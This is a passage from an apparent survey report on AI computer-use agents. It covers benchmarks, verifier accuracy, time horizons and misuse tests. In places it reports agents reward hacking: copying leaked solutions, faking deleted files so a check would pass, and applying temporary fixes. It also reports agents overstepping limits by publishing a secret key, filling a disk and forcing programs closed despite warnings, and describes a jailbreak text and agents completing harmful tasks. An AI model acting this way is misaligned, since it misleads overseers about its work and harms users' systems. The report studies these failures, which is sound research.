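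The team compared the verifier's outcome verdicts with human ones on 140 attempts labelled by Microsoft experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. A false positive is a failed attempt that the verifier passes, and a false negative is a successful one that it rejects.

| Verifier | False positives (Microsoft / outside) | False negatives (Microsoft / outside) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
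| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Only part of the improvement comes from using a newer model. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's false positives fell to 10% on Microsoft's set, but its false negatives rose to 44%.

False positives do more harm in training, because they reward failure. Even a low false positive rate matters when most attempts fail. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, then at the error rates on Microsoft's set, about 70% of the attempts that WebVoyager passes when using GPT-4o would be failures, compared with about 6% for the Universal Verifier. At the error rates on the outside set, the Universal Verifier's share would be about 32%. The human labels are also imperfect, since the outside annotators agreed with one another only about as often as they agreed with the verifier.

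A newer verifier, *VeriCUA* (2026), uses tools to gather its own evidence and gives no verdict on a requirement when it finds no evidence. Running it costs about ten times as much as asking a model for a single verdict.

### Reward hacking and persistence

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the testers had left an answer file on the machine, an agent could copy the invoice total from it without opening an invoice. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training an AI model, warns that reinforcement learning can reinforce this behavior, raising scores without improving ability.

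Software repair tasks give models many opportunities to cheat. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models asked to repair or write code found existing solutions in the project's stored history or in leftover copies, and used those. The developers removed the leaked solutions and prevented the agent from changing the test files.

*Tmax* (2026) describes a small shell agent that had to extract figures from a set of documents. The agent accidentally deleted the documents, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote out the invoice figures by hand. It noted in its reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state", but the attempt scored zero. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty computer systems, some agents set up a temporary recovery that would pass the checks instead of making a lasting repair.

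An agent can behave like this without suspecting that it is in a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across a weakness in the scoring while exploring their files as a normal part of a task. In the Hugging Face incident, which a later section describes, reward hacking reached an outside company's systems.

Persistence is harder to classify, because developers want it. Xue and colleagues found that their model quickly learned to recognise failure but had trouble learning when a task was finished. Too many examples of success made it stop early, and too few made it unable to stop. To encourage a struggling agent to explore further, their preliminary experiments divided each attempt's advantage by its number of steps, which penalised each step of a long failure less than each step of a short one. The Universal Verifier likewise deducts process points for "giving up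 after a single failed attempt".

This makes sense in a sandbox, where the obstacle is usually a slow page or a badly labelled menu. On an employer's network, the obstacle may be a deliberate limit, such as a folder that the agent has no permission to open. A reward based only on the final state doesn't distinguish between the two, so an agent could learn to work around refusals as well. This is an inference from how the reward works, not a measured effect. Developers can discourage this behaviour, as Rosset and colleagues did by excusing an agent that stops at a login page without a password and penalising unrequested side effects.

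### Who can build such an agent

Wang and colleagues released their recording tool, data, code and models, and Meituan published EvoCUA's code and the weights of its 32-billion-parameter model. ByteDance described its method for UI-TARS-2 in detail, but Xue and colleagues list the model as closed. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since combined much of what a newcomer needs in one free package, with more than 30,000 checkable tasks and lightweight sandboxes that do not require virtual machines.

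Computing power is still a barrier, though a lower one for small models. The main training run for the OpenCUA model that completed 23% of tasks took 96 graphics chips about 45 hours, which a small company could afford to rent. EvoCUA's experiments used more than a million chip-hours in total.

Most people who want a capable agent do not need to train one, because they can download an open-weight model. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, but not all of its training data or its full training process. The licence sets conditions for large commercial users. Many others lack the hardware to run K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters and would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed. People who can run it do so without Moonshot's supervision, which limits what safeguards can achieve.

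On short desktop tasks, open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones. In October 2025, OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% in the official OSWorld-Verified results, about 18 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent company Yutori reproduces these results in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). K3's benchmark table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists K3 at 84.8% and its best rival at 85.0%.

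The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on longer tasks. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open-weight model from April 2026, fully completed only 4.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's share. K3 did much better, with a partial score of 58.3% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). It was ahead of Opus 4.8 but about eight points behind Claude Fable 5, a closed model already available when K3 came out. By 3 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 77.9%, which widened the gap to almost 20 points.

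## What can agents do on a desktop, and where do they fail?

On desktop tasks that take a person a couple of minutes, the best agents now succeed more often than people did in the standard comparison. The agents still get something wrong on most tasks that take an hour or two. Most of the evidence comes from two tests by the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab.

### OSWorld and the human baseline

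The first test, OSWorld, has 369 tasks. Each starts from a saved virtual machine with certain files and windows open, and ends with a script that checks the machine's final state (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). When Xie and colleagues published the test in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed about 12%. People took a median of just under two minutes per task.

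Flaws in the test caused some of the failures. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the scoring script accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. Other tasks depended on websites that had since changed their layout or begun blocking automated visitors. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release, yet outside users still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix them, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

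The team mostly rewrote the scripts and left the tasks alone, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. It also offered to run developers' agents itself, because some developers had altered tasks on their own copies to get higher scores. But it kept the original study's figure for human performance, so later comparisons were between agents working on repaired tasks and people who had worked on faulty ones, which probably favors the agents slightly.

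When the repaired version came out in July 2025, the best system scored 60.8%. That December, an agent from Simular reached 72.6%, the first officially verified score above the human baseline, according to Yutori. The agent made ten attempts at each task and submitted the most promising one. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0%. Future Humanism (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026. By August, Claude Fable 5 had a verified score of 86.0%.

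The leading models now get similar scores on the test. In a comparison R&D World (2026) published in June, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 78.7% and 85.4%.

### Longer work: OSWorld 2.0

An agent's performance on two-minute tasks is a poor guide to whether it can do work that takes a person several hours. OSWorld 2.0, which the lab and its partners published in June 2026, has 108 tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own jobs. Two other people then worked through each task to confirm that it was possible and that the scoring was fair.

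One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges listed on a bank's website, and copy the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what it should do. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, so the agent should ask. A language model plays the employee and answers only from facts prepared for that task. The bank, the email service and the claims website are among 31 sites that the testers host themselves, so the pages stay the same between runs.

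Scripts check the result against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, such as the right account code or the right attachment. A language model judges matters that a script cannot, such as whether an email suits its context, and these account for 11.5% of the total score. The checkpoints produce two scores. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint *j* of task *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be that checkpoint's weight, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. Over *N* tasks:

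partial score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ

strict score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. Epoch AI uses the strict score in its progress chart.

Which score matters more depends on the job. A finance department will reject an expense claim that has one wrong account code. Someone attempting fraud on a thousand accounts can discard the failures, so an agent with a low strict score may be good enough.

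### From 20.6% to the latest scores

In June, the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* was Claude Opus 4.8, with a strict score of 20.6%. Higher scores followed within months. The results below come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, and from Steel, which tracks published results and notes how each developer obtained them.

| Agent | Strict score | Partial score | Source of the result |
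|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The test's creators, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5, lower listing | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, higher listing | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
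| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |

The highest strict score, 44.3%, means about 48 of the 108 tasks were completed, more than double the June figure. But the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same setting, 13 points apart, with no explanation. Anthropic's own average for the model over five runs, a partial score of 70.6%, is closer to the lower listing. A safer estimate is that the best agents fully complete 30% to 45% of the tasks.

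The choice of score also affects the ranking. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completes far fewer tasks in full.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. The test's two releases, in June and August, use different tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google reported results only for the tasks that work without internet access. According to Steel, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company modified both the tasks and the grading. The model's score of 77.9% therefore does not show that it leads its rivals, or how large the gap is between it and open-weight models such as Kimi K3. When OpenAI compared its model with Claude, it used Claude scores obtained under the official settings.

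Even with identical machines and tasks, the setup can matter as much as the model. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 configurations of models and settings on 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 76.9%, slightly above OpenAI's own figure. Kimi K3 reached only 28.5%, less than half of the 58.3% in Yutori's table, and Muse Spark 1.3 reached at most 34.0%. Differences in the harness and the selection of tasks may explain some of this, but a gap of a few points on a leaderboard isn't reliable evidence of a difference in ability.

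As of 5 December 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no results for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or for any Gemini 4 model. Snorkel AI does rank the first two on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in which agents can use a shell and other tools as well as the screen. Only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of tasks and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. OpenAI had reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra in September, but Snorkel AI's figures are for a revised version of the exam, so the lower score does not show that the newer model is worse.

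### Where long tasks go wrong

OSWorld 2.0 examines the agents' runs to explain why they failed. The agents lost track of what the task required more often than they had trouble clicking or writing code, which was seldom the cause.

Some agents failed to follow a constraint in the instructions, such as a file format or a naming rule. Others missed new information that arrived while they worked. In a task about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents disregarded these messages and continued with the old plan. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked a colleague's approval, while GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have preserved.

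Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In a visa task with missing financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete application, although they could have got the information by asking a single question. Many agents did not check their work. One read the rules for an expense claim and compared the receipts with the bank charges, but still submitted a report with wrong fields and missing documents.

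A few failures had more to do with the loop of taking a screenshot and then acting on it. On a hotel booking page, for example, a promotional pop-up keeps moving, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the agent has looked at a screenshot and chosen where to click, though people find closing it trivial. Of the tasks the annotators expected to take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, and 44% were hard.

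Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of around two and a half hours, and all of them scored zero on tasks longer than 163 minutes.

These findings describe models from the first half of 2026, and the analysis of their working habits is based on one run per model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of earlier requirements when the user changes the request, and at asking questions when the answer could change the result. Its higher partial score is consistent with that claim, but does not show which kinds of failure have become rarer.

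### Damage along the way

An agent can pass every checkpoint and still do harm that the user never notices. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has separate safety audits, which do not affect the score. One agent uploaded a software project and published a secret access key with it. Another noticed that the machine had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

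The researchers also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see how the agents got around obstacles. In about 33% of tasks an agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. Neither is necessarily wrong. The StateAct harness, for example, reads application data directly by design. But these workarounds become a problem when the interface contains a warning or a limit. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. One would expect this kind of persistence from training that rewards only the final state, although the study did not test the cause.

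Newer models may be more careful. On OpenAI's internal computer-use safety test, which uses tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

The earlier calculation for ten clicks extends to whole tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the probability of completing *n* steps is:

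*P* = *p*ⁿ

For the average run lengths given earlier, about 30 steps in the original OSWorld and 318 for Claude Opus 4.7 in OSWorld 2.0, the formula gives:

| Reliability per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step does well on the short test but succeeds only 4% of the time on the long one. Making its errors ten times rarer raises that rate to 73%, so a modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden leap.

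As with missed clicks, the formula is too pessimistic, because an agent can notice and correct errors. If it repairs a share *r* of them, and the repairs themselves cost nothing, the formula becomes:

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time has a 4% chance of completing 318 steps if it repairs none of its errors. Repairing half of them raises that chance to 20%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 73%, the same as making a tenth as many errors. Some errors cannot be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

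If no error were recoverable, Claude Opus 4.7's score of 78.0% on the short test would imply a reliability of about 99.2% per step. At that rate, its strict score over 318 steps would be about 7%, but it achieved 13.9%. Recovery from errors may explain part of the difference. The mix of task lengths may also contribute, because the shorter tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much easier to complete than the average length suggests.

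Agents have plenty of room to recover from mistakes more often. In the June runs, recovering from mistakes or repairing them made up less than 7% of every model's activity. Allowing GPT-5.5 more steps did not help much, as its strict score was 13% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

The assumption of independent errors fails too. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from the original OSWorld. It fully completed 87.2% of them in an average run and 88.0% at least once in the five runs, so it failed the same six tasks every time. If its failures had been random, it would have completed nearly every task at least once. The model may have misunderstood those six tasks in the same way each time, or the grading scripts may still be rejecting correct answers. Either way, an average success rate doesn't show that an agent may be almost certain to complete one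 task and almost certain to fail another, and trying again helps only with tasks in between.

### Time and cost

Speed was an obvious weakness of agents in 2025. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) compared the steps taken by 16 agents with an efficient sequence of human steps for each of the 369 tasks. Even the best agents took considerably more steps than necessary. Most of the delay came from calls to the language model to plan the next action or review the last one.

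By September 2026, agents had caught up with humans on short tasks. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and took an average of about 90 seconds per task, at a cost of $0.53. The human median was 112 seconds, but the comparison is approximate because that figure covers all 369 original tasks and the agent was tested on only 50 of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about the same in 127 seconds for $0.11, while Kimi K3 needed more than seven minutes for a similar score.

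Working faster at each step does not always save time. An older Gemini model took 492 seconds per task when set to reason very little, but 268 seconds when set to reason more, because with more reasoning it stopped repeating failed actions. The researchers also built a system that returned screenshots within 28 milliseconds, instead of the usual two to three seconds. GPT-6 Astra became slower with this system, taking 99 seconds per task, because screenshots often arrived before the program had responded and the agent had to look again. Sending several actions in one reply did save time. When the researchers allowed only one action per reply, the average time at the model's highest reasoning setting rose from 127 to 183 seconds, with no change in the score.

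GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 75.0% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 15 minutes and costing $7.39 per task. OpenAI's own estimates, which used a simulation and a different selection of tasks, were about 40 minutes for Astra and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times for Astra are well below the human median of 1.6 hours.

The cost per attempt understates what a user pays for finished work. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, but about $350 for each task it completed in full. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt for Sai, or about $56 per completed task. StateAct's figures work out to about $29 per completed task. These figures exclude the time needed to check which attempts succeeded. Prices are still falling. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than Fable 5.1, and produces output up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's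 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Is computer use solved?

Furze's judgement that the newest models had mostly solved computer use matches what their makers say. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). The results on short tasks support this. Astra also scored above 90% at its best settings on two other tests that Aggarwal and colleagues ran, one of which consisted of long tasks, but those tests give partial credit and use language models as graders.

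The strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 are much harder to reconcile with the word "solved", because agents leave a mistake in more than half of the long tasks. Perfection is not a fair standard, since people failed more than a quarter of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but this failure rate is still too high to call the tasks solved. Results from narrower professional tests don't support the word either. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, the best agent passes 15.8% of tasks.

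XLANG Lab links its OSWorld leaderboard to Computer Agent Arena, where people set their own tasks and choose between two agents' attempts. Their votes show which agent they preferred, but not whether it completed the task, since both attempts may have been wrong.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in who checks the work. A consultant who uses an agent all day can spot a wrong figure and have the agent fix it, so an attempt that is three-quarters right saves a good deal of time. The strict score is the better guide for an agent that runs overnight unsupervised.

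## What can agents do in a shell, and how long can they work alone?

Most of the evidence about long unattended work comes from agents that use a shell. A shell suits a language model because commands and their results are both text, and the model was trained on a vast number of commands, programs and error messages. When a command fails, the shell usually prints a reason, such as a missing file or a denied permission, which helps the model choose its next command.

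An agent with a shell can also install or write the tools it lacks. To extract the text of 2,000 scanned letters, for example, it can install a text-recognition program, write a short script that runs the program on every file, and correct the script if some pages come out blank.

An agent can also work on other machines this way. Servers, the computers that run websites, databases and email, often have no screen, so administrators manage them by typing commands from another computer. With the right credentials, an agent can restart a website, restore a backup or use one script to update forty servers. This work is still far from routine for agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on the company's internal database migration tasks, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

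### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark for agents working in a shell. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led its first release, in May 2025, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Each task has written instructions, a sandbox with the necessary files, and automatic tests that check the result.

In one early task, which Epoch AI uses as an example, the agent must fit curves to peaks in a set of measurements. For each peak, it must write four numbers, including the position and height, to a file with a prescribed structure. An agent might open the data to see how the columns are arranged, install a curve-fitting library, write a script, check that the curves follow the peaks, and save the numbers. The tests read the saved file, so an agent that finds the right curves but mislabels the numbers fails.

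Terminal-Bench 3.0 covers a wider range of work than earlier versions, with 74 tasks in seven domains. Agents' output now includes database snapshots, engineering drawings, mathematical proofs and musical scores. Before accepting a task, reviewers try it with a leading agent, a reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat. Agents can use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the task. When an agent finishes, the harness copies its files into a separate container that holds the tests, so the agent cannot tamper with the tests. According to Epoch AI, the score is the share of tasks solved, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set.

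The same model can get very different scores on different versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | – | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 19.1% |

The version 4.0 scores come from OpenAI, which reports each model's best result across all reasoning settings. Astra's score on version 2.1 comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and the rest come from the Terminal-Bench team.

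The 50-point drop in Claude Fable 5's score and the 11-point rise that followed reflect changes to the benchmark, not to the model's ability. Version 3.0 has much harder tasks. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave agents eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two provoked refusals, two had published solutions and two had unresolved technical faults. Repairs alone can change a score considerably. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1% after the team fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

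For a fair comparison, developers now have to rerun their agents only when the first part of the version number changes. A change in the second part, as from 4.0 to 4.1, affects only the grading, so the team can regrade files it has already saved. Until it does, scores from the two versions measure slightly different things. Small gaps within one version also mean little. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on version 4.0 amounts to less than one and a half of the 66 tasks.

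### METR's time horizon

An agent's success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR chose this measure because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

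METR's set of 228 tasks, in use from January 2026, covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts each, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

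log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose the fit gives α = 5.48 and β = 0.693. The horizon is then 240 minutes, or four hours. With this β, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success:

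| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of only one.

A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its own horizon, it always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

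| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a correction that METR made in March. The Opus 4.5 figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who gave them in March. The Opus 4.6 interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein had publicly stressed how noisy the estimates were. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its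 tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is rough because most of the human times in the new set are estimates, but it fits the earlier measurements. At that rate, a horizon of twelve hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. Between 2019 and 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

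### Objections to the measure

The human times for long tasks are weakly supported, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set estimated to take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, although it also depends on the choice of tasks. METR found that its January changes to the task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

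Nguyen and Fithian question whether a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. In METR's data, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so nobody can say exactly how large an advance was.

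METR also reports an 80% horizon, but many jobs need an agent that almost never fails. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same.

The most important practical objection is that ordinary work is messier than the tests, and METR agrees. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require little knowledge of a particular workplace, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

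How much worse is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work to estimate horizons at 80% reliability of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine for Google's. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is indirect, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a separate capability index. Still, according to Faisal, OpenAI reported that month that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

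### Hours and days without supervision

OpenAI's use of coding agents in its own research is one of the best-documented cases of long unattended work. Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* reports that by September 2026, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the company's research operation. That figure measures how much the agents were used, and would include a night spent on a failed experiment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August, researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks, including building software, running experiments and troubleshooting, but seldom used them for high-level planning.

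OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result.

People can also divide a job among several agents, or have one agent hand out parts of it to others. Each agent has its own context window, which then fills more slowly. This helps most when the parts of the job are independent. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand agents could solve side by side, and counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what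 has already failed. Checking thousands of machines for one that is out of date is easy to divide, so an attacker could gain a lot from a team of agents even if each has a short time horizon.

In Terminal-Bench 4.0, time limits rarely stop the leading models, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble with both the length and time limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the full test, more than three times as many as Opus 5.

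An agent that works for a long time may be pursuing the wrong goal. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model's successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

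Judgement was also a weakness in the November results. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on real tasks from its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

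An agent that keeps trying has more chances to do something its user would not want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that a limited group of staff used internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

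## Do agents carry out harmful requests?

An agent that can work alone for hours is also useful to someone with a harmful goal, unless it refuses. In published tests, some models refuse nearly every harmful task, while others refuse almost none. Researchers have tested some models both as agents and as chatbots, and most of these refuse less often as agents.

### How a misuse test works

Researchers test agents for misuse by giving them harmful tasks on a simulated machine. An agent may refuse, try and fail, or succeed. Counting only refusals would not distinguish an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails from one that succeeds, so several tests also check whether the agent completed the task.

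*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) was an early test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. It had 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, expanded to 440 versions by varying the detail and hints. The agent used imitation tools, such as an email function that sends nothing. Its harm score was the average share of checks it passed, such as whether a payment went to the right account. Each task also had a harmless version that needed similar skills, to measure how well a model performed when it had no reason to refuse.

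Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. Adding a reusable text designed to defeat chatbots' refusals raised Claude's harm score to 68.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, Claude did about as well as on the harmless ones, so the added text had not made it less capable.

### Harmful tasks on a working machine

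*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the imitation tools with a working Linux machine in a sandbox. Its test, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks. Half are jobs on the machine, such as stealing credentials, tampering with data or disabling defences, and half are requests for harmful content, such as fake news. The paper calls the tasks expert-written, although language models drafted some of them and people then revised and rated the drafts. Agents had 15 steps and one attempt per task. A program then inspected the machine, for example checking whether the firewall was off.

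These are the results for the 52 machine tasks, with no special prompting to get round refusals:

| Model | Completed by shell | Refused by shell | Completed by screen | Refused by screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 1.9% |
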